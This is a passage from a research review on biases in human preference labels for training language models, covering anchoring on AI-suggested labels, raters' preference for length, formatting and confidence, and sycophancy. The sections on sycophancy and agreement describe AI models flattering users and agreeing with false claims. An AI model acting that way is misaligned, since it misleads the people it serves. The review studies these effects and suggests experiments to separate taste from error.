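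The reactor gap is an error only if the two prompts are equivalent, and a single researcher judged that they were. A rater who knows little about reactors might reasonably think maximizing power output is less dangerous than overriding controls. A follow-up survey with reworded items also found some sensitivity to wording, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts.

### Do inconsistent raters lean towards leniency?

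Ghafouri and colleagues make a stronger claim about PluriHarms as a whole, that rater inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness instead of adding symmetrical noise. They sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme. The ratio divides the variance of a rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected from the same number of scores drawn at random from all her ratings. A ratio near 1 means that her scores vary about as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half.

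The ratio compares the variance of a rater's scores within a theme with the variance across all her scores, so scoring nearly everything at the top of the scale doesn't by itself make her look consistent. If she gives 100 to almost everything, both variances are small, and her ratio will be about 1 as long as her few low scores are scattered at random. The limits of the scale do restrict how far raw scores can move, which may be why so few people contradicted themselves on the harmless Goldman Sachs prompts.

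A subtler version of the objection still applies after this adjustment. For example, two raters might each judge ten harmful prompts on one theme and ten harmless prompts on other subjects.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful prompts | 90 for all ten | 90 for the worst five, 10 for the rest |
| Ten harmless prompts | 10 for all ten | 10 for all ten |
| Average score | 50 | 30 |
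| Inconsistency ratio on the harmful theme | 0 | About 1.4 |

Both raters apply a fixed rule and would give the same scores tomorrow. The lenient rater has a high ratio only because her threshold falls in the middle of the theme, so she separates the worst prompts from the milder ones. The strict rater's scores are all near the top within that theme, so there is no variance to measure. Differences in threshold could therefore produce a negative correlation between inconsistency and severity even if every rater were consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues report no check that rules this out. Asking the same people to rate identical prompts again would rule it out, but PluriHarms contains no exact repeats.

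The effect of removing inconsistent raters also looks smaller on inspection. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6. The 18.6% figure for flipped majority verdicts comes from simulations that repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with draws from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when the five came from the consistent half and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 would be 11.3%. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which may be how the 18.6% figure arose. Without a randomly chosen half of the raters for comparison, we can't tell how many of the 17 flips are due to inconsistency rather than chance.

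### Replies to the view that such errors average out

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that aggregation may not eliminate some errors, because they depend systematically on wording and content. They are responding to the objection that inconsistencies are minor and disappear in large datasets. They also argue that a label with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a preference that holds only under one wording, and that a single noise parameter cannot represent the difference. This is their response to the suggestion that richer statistical models, with separate parameters for each rater or item, could absorb the errors, though they accept that such models exist. They also cite the link between inconsistency and leniency as a pattern that standard noise models handle badly.

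They argue that inconsistencies persist even among people who pass attention checks and judge clear cases reliably, so inattention alone doesn't explain them. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in ordinary preference datasets, or whether filtering or reweighting raters improves the resulting reward model.

The reactor prompts support the first answer better than the inconsistency ratio does, because they show a wording effect that remained after averaging the responses of about 90 people. Still, two of the three equivalent pairs fit the opposing view. The prompts are evidence that wording effects can survive pooling, but three pairs are far too few to estimate how often they do.

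A "don't know" option lets raters say they have no preference, but its effect has varied between studies. Ghafouri and colleagues point to surveys in which adding one changed the results dramatically. In the 2022 hate speech experiment, however, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that fewer than 3% of the raters' answers were "don't know" when the option was available, and that the distribution of labels did not change. Few people may have been unsure about these tweets, but people who answer to seem cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, would also leave the option unused.

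### Choosing a side or estimating an amount

Changing the form of the answer can have a larger effect than changing the wording. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which fans wagered more than $20,000 over a full season of American professional football. Some bet against a point spread. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favorite pays only if the team wins by more than seven. The researchers used spreads large enough to make the underdog the better bet.

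The crowd picked favorites more often than underdogs, even when bettors knew the spreads were unfair to favorites. The bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues suggest that fans credited their intuition when they won and explained away their losses. When fans instead estimated how many points the favorite would win by, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate.

The format of a question can determine whether people with the same knowledge share a bias or make errors that mostly cancel. Suppose a favorite should win by five points and the spread is seven, so the underdog is the right pick. Fans asked to pick a side can easily answer the simpler question of who will win, and nearly all of them will then choose the favorite. If the same fans estimate the margin instead, one may say two points and another nine, but the errors fall on both sides and the estimates average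 about five, which is below the spread and so favors the underdog.

A pairwise preference resembles the bet in this respect, because a rater asked which answer about Everest is better may instead decide which one sounds more like an expert. Asking for a number can also bias judgment. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, it pulled people towards the bet with the larger prize. Unlike a football margin, a helpfulness score also has no natural unit and no result that everyone eventually sees.

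### One answer at a time or two side by side

Formats also differ in whether raters see an alternative. Christopher Hsee studied this in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), using two secondhand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the larger dictionary, $27 against $19. Among people who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more, $24 against $20. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect without a comparison, but few buyers know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see another number.

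Raters usually see two answers together, while most users see only one. A difference that stands out in a comparison may therefore count for more in the reward model than it does in use. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later called this distinction bias, and Kern and colleagues consider it as one explanation for their one-screen results. Comparison can also improve a judgment, as it arguably did for the dictionaries. Someone who reads only that water boils at 100 °C at any altitude may accept it, but she has a reason to check if she also sees a rival answer of 70 °C.

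Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared the two formats using 720 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset, each with two answers. The 33 raters came from a graduate computer science course. In one session, they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. In another, they saw the same two answers together and chose one or neither. Two people judged each prompt in both formats. The researchers counted the higher-scoring answer as the rater's choice and equal scores as no preference.

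| Comparison | Same verdict | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, both scoring answers separately | 54% | 14% |
| Two raters, both choosing between answers | 59% | 19% |
| One rater, separate scores against direct choice | 60% | 12% |

Developers often prefer pairwise choices because they assume people make them more reliably. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for this, since raters agreed with each other to a similar degree in both formats. One person's verdicts in the two formats matched barely more often than two people's verdicts in the same format. Most mismatches between formats involved a tie in one and a preference in the other, and the preference reversed in 12% of cases.

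Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that the formats may measure related but different things. Random error could be a simpler explanation for much of the mismatch, and they can't rule it out because nobody repeated the task in the same format. In the small study of repeated comparisons described at the start, people chose the same side only 68% of the time even though the format had not changed.

The separate scores did help explain why raters in direct comparisons preferred the first answer more often than the second (43% against 37%). The first answers had also earned more top marks when raters saw each answer alone (23% against 16%), so Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute the lead to quality rather than position.

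The format also affected which prompts raters appeared to disagree on. A prompt counted as ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart, and only about a quarter of the prompts that were ambiguous in one format were also ambiguous in the other. With two raters per prompt, chance alone will move many prompts in and out of this group. A developer who discards disputed pairs after one round of labeling may therefore be removing pairs that would have looked uncontroversial in a different format.

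## Anchoring on suggestions and earlier values

The form of a question can bias raters, and many screens add another source of error by displaying a possible answer, such as a suggested label. Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or suggestion seen beforehand, whereas a contrast effect pushes the judgment away from the previous item.

Tversky and Kahneman published the standard demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. That 20-point difference is about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

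Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water on Everest might start at 100 °C and stop at 85 °C, which is too high. Other psychologists explain anchoring by selective recall. When people consider whether the anchor could be right, they recall facts that fit it and then give those facts too much weight. Selective recall seems to explain the effect of a suggested label better, because a choice between two options has no scale to adjust along. A rater who reads that the second answer is probably better may look harder for its merits.

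People may also treat an anchor as a hint about the answer. A few later studies that used visibly random numbers, such as die rolls, found no anchoring. But absurd anchors have also shifted estimates. People asked whether Gandhi died before or after age 9 later guessed that he died at 50, on average, compared with 67 for those asked about age 140.

### When anchors offset one another

Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas (2023), in *Extremizing Judgements Produces More Inaccurate Individuals but Wiser Crowds*, describe the average estimate of an anchored group as a weighted average:

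$$\mu_A = wA + (1 - w)\mu$$

Here μ is the group's average without an anchor, *A* is the anchor and *w* is the strength of the pull, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (everyone repeats the anchor). Suppose an answer deserves 60 points out of 100, raters without an anchor give it 60 on average, and *w* is 0.3.

| Score displayed beforehand | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 80 for everyone | 66 |
| 80 for half the raters, 40 for the other half | 60 |
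| 80 for half the raters, 20 for the other half | 57 |
| A random number from 0 to 100 for each rater | 57 |

More raters would not change any of these averages. In the third row, each rating moves 6 points up or down, and the movements cancel because the anchors lie equally far above and below 60. The effects of random anchors don't necessarily cancel. In the last row, the anchors average 50, so they lower the group average by 3 points.

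Anchors can improve a group's average estimate if the group is already biased. Barrera-Lemarchand and Navajas simulated a crowd guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower, which they set at 324 meters. Without anchors, the average guess was 250. In their model, an anchor's pull weakens as it gets further from the truth. An anchor of 10 meters brings half the crowd to an average of about 109, and an anchor of 1,000 brings the other half to about 488. The combined average is 298, much closer to the true height. In three experiments with 1,136 participants, this method made individuals less accurate but the combined crowd more accurate. It depends on choosing suitable anchors, and their midpoint has to lie on the same side of the crowd's unanchored average as the true value.

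### Anchors on the screen

Annotation screens seldom vary their anchors in this way. Most display one value to everyone who judges an item.

| Anchor | Who sees the same one | What is likely to remain after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Default slider position | Everyone, on every item | Scores closer to the default |
| Suggested label | Everyone who judges the item | The suggesting model's consistent mistakes |
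| Pre-filled choice | Everyone who judges the item | The same mistakes, perhaps more of them, since accepting takes no effort |
| Displayed model name | Everyone who judges that model's answers | A bonus or penalty for the model |
| Another rater's score | Everyone who judges the item later | That rater's error, now shared by the others |

The slider's starting value is the least harmful of these anchors when raters score answers separately. If the slider starts at 50 and *w* is 0.3, answers that deserve 80 and 60 receive 71 and 57, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. When raters see another rater's score, the random error in that score also tends to cancel over many items, but it no longer cancels within a single item, as in Simoiu and colleagues' crowds that saw the running consensus.

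Suggestions from a language model are more dangerous because one model may make the same kind of mistake on thousands of items. Suppose raters compare confident and hesitant answers that are equally good. The model suggests the confident answer in 70% of pairs, and each suggestion adds 0.8 to the log-odds that a rater chooses the suggested answer. Raters then choose the confident answer 57.6% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to score confident answers 0.31 higher, even if no rater cares about tone.

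### Five votes and one suggestion

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested whether a majority vote removes the influence of suggested labels. Their preregistered experiment collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 people recruited through Prolific. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Raters could apply any of 20 labels to a quote, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five people annotated each quote, and a label entered the final set if at least three applied it.

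A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen. The first read them in a list headed "Suggested tags", the second read the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the labels already highlighted in the interface. The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the raters also applied.

| Raters who had to apply the label | No suggestions | With suggestions, across the three forms |
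|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The majority vote did not remove the shift and may well have enlarged it. If raters applied every suggested label independently and with the same probability, majority-vote rates of 40% and 84% would correspond to individual rates of about 45% and 70%. A 25-point shift among individuals would then become a 44-point shift in the stored labels. This estimate is rough because unanimous votes were more common than the calculation predicts, which suggests that some labels were much easier to agree on than others.

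The shift also changed what an analyst would conclude. Without suggestions, the majority found only four quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4's list was on the screen.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels to grade GPT-4. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most of the correct labels and adds few wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When they repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama 3.1, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who relied on the assisted labels would conclude that both models were much better at the task than the unassisted labels indicated. Comparing the models with each other would not have exposed the problem, because their labels matched each other (0.62) more closely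 than either model's matched the unassisted labels.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. About 12% of answers to simple comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. Raters who saw suggestions took longer per quote, though they also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful. They reported more confidence in their work. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not make them noticeably more skeptical.

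### Anchoring or good advice?

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. Raters who have to check 20 labels against every quote will overlook some, and suggestions can help them catch those. Some of the 15 additional quotes about data may have been real cases that the control group missed. The labels also required interpretation, and the unassisted raters often disagreed, so their majority label is a baseline that could itself be wrong.

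A test would need items with known answers and suggestions of known quality. If a suggestion is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the rater's, it should shift the rater's log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39. A suggestion that raters can see came from a coin toss should not shift them at all. Researchers could randomly assign raters to one of these two kinds of suggestion or to none. Raters who are only taking advice should ignore the coin-toss suggestions and shift by about 1.39 in response to the more accurate ones. Raters who are anchored will also shift toward the coin-toss suggestions.

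Pooled labels can become less accurate even when raters use advice sensibly. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time on their own, and all see the same suggestion, which is right 80% of the time.

| Procedure | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| One rater alone | 70% |
| The suggestion alone | 80% |
| Majority of five raters who follow the suggestion | 80% |
| Majority of five raters who never see it | 84% |
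| Five independent votes, with the suggestion deciding three-to-two splits | 88% |

Each rater improves her accuracy by following the suggestion, but the five votes then contain no more information than the suggestion did. This is an argument for having raters judge before they see the suggestion.

Experiments with known answers fit both explanations to some degree. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Some raters worked alone, some saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, and some reviewed subtasks that Google's Gemini had mostly filled in. Three raters voted on each item. Where Sonnet's answer was wrong, the vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. Where Gemini was wrong, its help lowered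 accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. Where the models were right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's. These losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

Raters who reasonably trust a fallible source would also do worse when it is wrong, and Shi and colleagues did not treat the differences between conditions as causal effects. The way the candidates were shown counts against simple anchoring on the model's first choice. They appeared in random order without their ranks, so raters couldn't have known which one the model ranked first. Yet when the top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list seldom picked the right one (11% and 16% of the time on two of the tasks). The wrong answer that the model ranked first was probably more convincing to people too.

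In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure "according to the AI" that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. Raters caught 82% of typing errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of conceptual errors, which required understanding the reporting rules. If those rates applied to every rater independently, a majority of five would catch 96% of the typing errors and 18% of the conceptual ones. Pooling would therefore leave a dataset whose remaining errors were mostly conceptual.

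Starting with three correct or three incorrect suggestions made no clear difference to how raters treated the next seven. Nobody told them which suggestions were wrong, and they may not have noticed the errors that should have made them more suspicious. Effort had a somewhat larger effect. When raters had to type in the correct figure to reject a suggested one, they rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues had no group without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions themselves changed accuracy.

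*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives the clearest sign that a displayed verdict has an effect of its own. People checked sentences written by an AI model, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On sentences where the fact-checker was unsure, showing its label, explanation and confidence made people rely on it too much. On the same sentences, showing only search results and quotations helped people when the fact-checker was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong, although this benefit disappeared as they gained practice.

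### How much is known about pairwise preferences

All these experiments used labels, figures or factual verdicts, and there is little evidence from pairwise preference tasks. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned raters to see a suggested winner while they compared two language model answers. The closest studies tested the effects of displayed names and of false reminders of a rater's own choice.

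In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), 556 people compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's versions and chose which better matched a given style, such as a sonnet. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without names, 47.8% with the correct names and 61.5% with the names swapped. Going from correct to swapped names raised the log-odds of picking GPT-4's version by 0.56. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found a similar effect with reworded texts. People preferred the AI's version 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% when it was labeled as human.

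This is anchoring only in a loose sense, because a name gives readers a reason to expect quality rather than a starting value. Queneau's fame may also have contributed to the effect. Preference raters usually compare two AI models, whose names might matter less. Still, both studies show that a label beside the text can change a pairwise choice.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers. On four trials per person, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of these trials. One described the switched answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet. The rejected answer appeared alone, so participants had to rely on memory, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Wu did not measure whether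 a suggestion changes a new comparison. But the result suggests that raters will approve many incorrectly stored preferences if a platform asks them to confirm their choices without showing both answers again.

Suggestions can also reach raters from outside the annotation screen. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, mentions that its guidelines for human annotators addressed the use of language models. If several raters consult the same model about a pair, they share an anchor that the labels do not record.

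## Preferences for confidence, length, formatting and agreement

Software can hide a suggested label or swap the order of two answers, but neither change affects an answer's tone, length, layout or agreement with the user.

In *PARIKSHA*, a study of language models in ten Indian languages, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found that longer answers won more often than shorter ones, even after they balanced answer order and combined raters' votes. They showed each model's answers equally often as option A and option B and took the majority verdict of three raters on each pair. When they repeated some pairs with the answers swapped, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time.

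Raters share these leanings because they can see at a glance that an answer is long, neatly laid out and confidently worded, while finding out whether it is true may take several minutes. Watts and colleagues' raters found it harder to score single answers than to compare two, partly because scoring meant searching online for made-up facts. These cues also point to the better answer fairly often, since people who know a subject can usually say more about it, and with more confidence. A rater who relies on them may well do better than chance, but all the raters who rely on them will be wrong about the same pairs.

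### Confidence and the errors raters miss

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early controlled study of how tone affects judgments of accuracy. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions were to use short, simple words or complex, technical language, and some answers had no style instruction. The 1,500 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice.

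One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. The researchers told the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, that had a factual error.

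| Style requested | Reported by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

In the first three rows, the crowdworkers ranked the styles in the reverse order of their accuracy. In cautious answers, they reported a little over half as many errors as the researchers found, but in assertive answers they reported only about a tenth as many. Complexity had no clear effect on the errors they reported.

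The figures come from roughly 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, but only a very large mistake by them could account for the whole gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Pooling may have widened that gap. Hosking and colleagues collected about four verdicts per answer and kept the most common one, which hides any error that most raters overlook. If each rater independently noticed an error 30% of the time, four raters pooled this way would report it only about 22% of the time, counting a tie as half. Raters also had little time. They earned £0.60 per pair at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

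In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues examined which errors an overall quality score reflects. One group checked the answers for ten kinds of error, and another scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest.

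Raters may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't notice them, rather than because they didn't care. When the same people marked errors first and scored quality afterwards, their scores followed the errors more closely. But asking them about errors may also have made errors seem more important to them, so this evidence is only suggestive.

General impressions also affected specific judgments. Hosking and colleagues paired some questions with answers to different questions. Crowdworkers correctly rated these answers as irrelevant, but also rated them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the question.

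The study is weaker evidence that raters prefer confidence for its own sake. Assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68), and cautious answers got the lowest scores, but the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. One cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin gave a disclaimer about limited knowledge and then instructions for making regular gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down for failing to answer the question, regardless of its tone.

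Watts and colleagues later reported a related problem in pairwise choices. When raters had judged that both answers contained made-up information, people still picked a winner 53% of the time, and GPT-4 as a judge did so 87% of the time. Picking one isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may be better in other respects, but the stored label would still reward an answer that contains made-up information.

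### Length, formatting and vocabulary in French votes

Compar:IA is a French government website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the voters are unpaid, need no account and nearly always write their own questions. Many use the site at schools and universities.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzes 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner across 116 models. It extends the Bradley–Terry model so that the log-odds of winning depend on which two models wrote the answers and on how the answers differ in presentation. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

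| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting included | With length and language also included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

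Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, a measure that barely depends on an answer's total length. Readability and average sentence length made no clear difference. The formatting estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headers, lists and bold text, and the data can't fully separate the effects of features that occur together.

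Each association is small. If two answers are otherwise equal, 11% higher odds mean that the one with more bold text wins 52.6% of the time. But the features often occur together, so the associations can add up. An answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text, headers, length and vocabulary variety would have odds of about 1.5 to 1 and win 60% of the time. In log-odds that is 0.41, almost exactly the confidence bonus assumed in the section on reward models. Position made no detectable difference, with the first model winning 49.94% of votes.

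These figures are averages, and the effects varied with answer length and task. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer answers. Code blocks helped in coding tasks (+13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%), although Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks by keyword and call this analysis exploratory.

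Bold text was also less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. With all features included, the association was 15.8% when people voted after one question and 3.1% when they had asked at least two. The association for vocabulary variety hardly changed (16.2% and 13.7%). Voters may rely less on visible structure after seeing more of what each model can do. But voters choose whether to continue, so those who do may instead differ in their questions or habits.

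### Why length matters less in some datasets

Length barely mattered in *SocialArena*, the role-play comparison described earlier, or in Anthropic's public preference data from 2022. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that preferred texts were on average 16 characters, or about three words, longer than rejected ones. An average doesn't show how often the longer answer won, but a strong preference for length would probably have produced a bigger difference.

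The *SocialArena* paper credits three features of its design: short replies, detailed criteria and a required justification for each choice. Short replies probably matter a lot. They differed in length by 14 tokens on average, whereas a typical Compar:IA answer runs to 691 tokens, which leaves far more room for one answer to be longer than the other. Required justifications can't be the whole explanation, because Watts and colleagues also had raters explain their choices aloud, and those raters still favored longer answers. Their preference was slightly stronger than that of GPT-4, which chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because some of the longest answers contained gibberish. Hosking and colleagues also found that people preferred longer answers until repetition became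 a problem.

The preference for length may also depend on the answer's purpose. Compar:IA users often ask about science and schoolwork, where more detail can help, while excess length makes a line of dialogue worse.

The two results are also closer than they look, because they measure different things. If differences in length follow a bell curve, Compar:IA's 8.3% means that the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins about 51.6% of the time, after adjusting for formatting and language. In *SocialArena*, the longer reply's unadjusted win rate is 51.05%. Compar:IA's unadjusted preference for length is probably stronger than its adjusted one, since the estimate shrank substantially when Zilinskas and colleagues added the language features. No study has varied reply length, criteria and type of task one at a time, so their separate contributions remain unknown.

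### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with users when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origins in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a logistic regression to find which features predicted the raters' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

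Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. For each, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that persuasively agreed with it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The raters did not necessarily share the user's belief, so the test measures how well outsiders detect a persuasive falsehood, not how much people like being told they are right. As with the Everest pair, more votes would help only on misconceptions that most raters recognize.

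Newer data suggest that the preference for agreement is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

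| | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all pairs | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

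Including pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable makes the preference for agreement look weaker than it is. When the answers differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that much of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right, and they see little support for the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

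Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its gap was largest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. Its voters are usually the people who asked the question, so they may be judging answers about their own behavior. The Anthropic raters were crowdworkers who acted as users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these differences in the raters' roles may explain part of the contrast, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and models.

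Even correct labels can train a reward model to favor agreement when the user is wrong. Suppose users are right in 80% of pairs, and raters always prefer agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. Every label is correct, but agreement wins 80% of the time, so a reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones gives agreement a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.39. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern.

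Experiments with live chatbots show more directly how people respond to agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

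Two other studies suggest that people dislike being challenged more than they like being flattered. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, either to discuss policy or to get feedback on emails they had written. The version instructed to put accuracy first was the most accurate when a simulated user pushed back, at 81.9% compared with 59.6% for the ordinary model. But people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The two versions told to be more agreeable were rated no better than the ordinary model, which was already fairly sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative responses than for critical ones, but fell as responses became sycophantic. If raters behave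 similarly, their labels are biased partly because they penalize responses that correct people.

### Taste or error?

These preferences are not necessarily mistakes. A longer answer may include a step that a shorter one omits. Headings and bold text can help people find and remember what matters. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such signals improved learning, although it covered teaching materials rather than competing answers. Their own results partly fit this view. Extra length helped long answers less than short ones, and code blocks hurt answers in writing tasks, neither of which would be expected if voters simply liked length and code blocks.

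Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study overlooked most factual errors in assertive answers, even when instructed to look for them. This can't be a matter of taste, because they were judging whether statements were true.

Votes alone can't show which account is right. Zilinskas and colleagues found that models which format more also tend to rank higher (a correlation of 0.60). This would happen if formatting won votes, or if better models formatted their answers more. Adjusting the rankings for style did not bring them clearly closer to the results of independent tests of ability.

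Whether a preference is an error depends on the property and the standard used to judge it. Preferring a confident but false answer is an error if the standard is truth. By that standard, preferring an answer that agrees with the user is an error only when the user is wrong. Truth doesn't apply to a preference for bold text, but that preference can still be an error if the rater would choose differently after trying to use both answers. If the rater would still choose the bold version, the preference is a matter of taste, and the dataset should arguably record it.

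### Experiments that could separate them

Zilinskas and colleagues propose randomly adding or removing formatting while keeping the content of answers fixed. The difference in votes would then measure the effect of formatting, even if better models tend to format more. A preference for formatting would not necessarily be an error, because readers might find the formatted version easier to use. To check this, researchers would also need to test how quickly and accurately people find information in each version.

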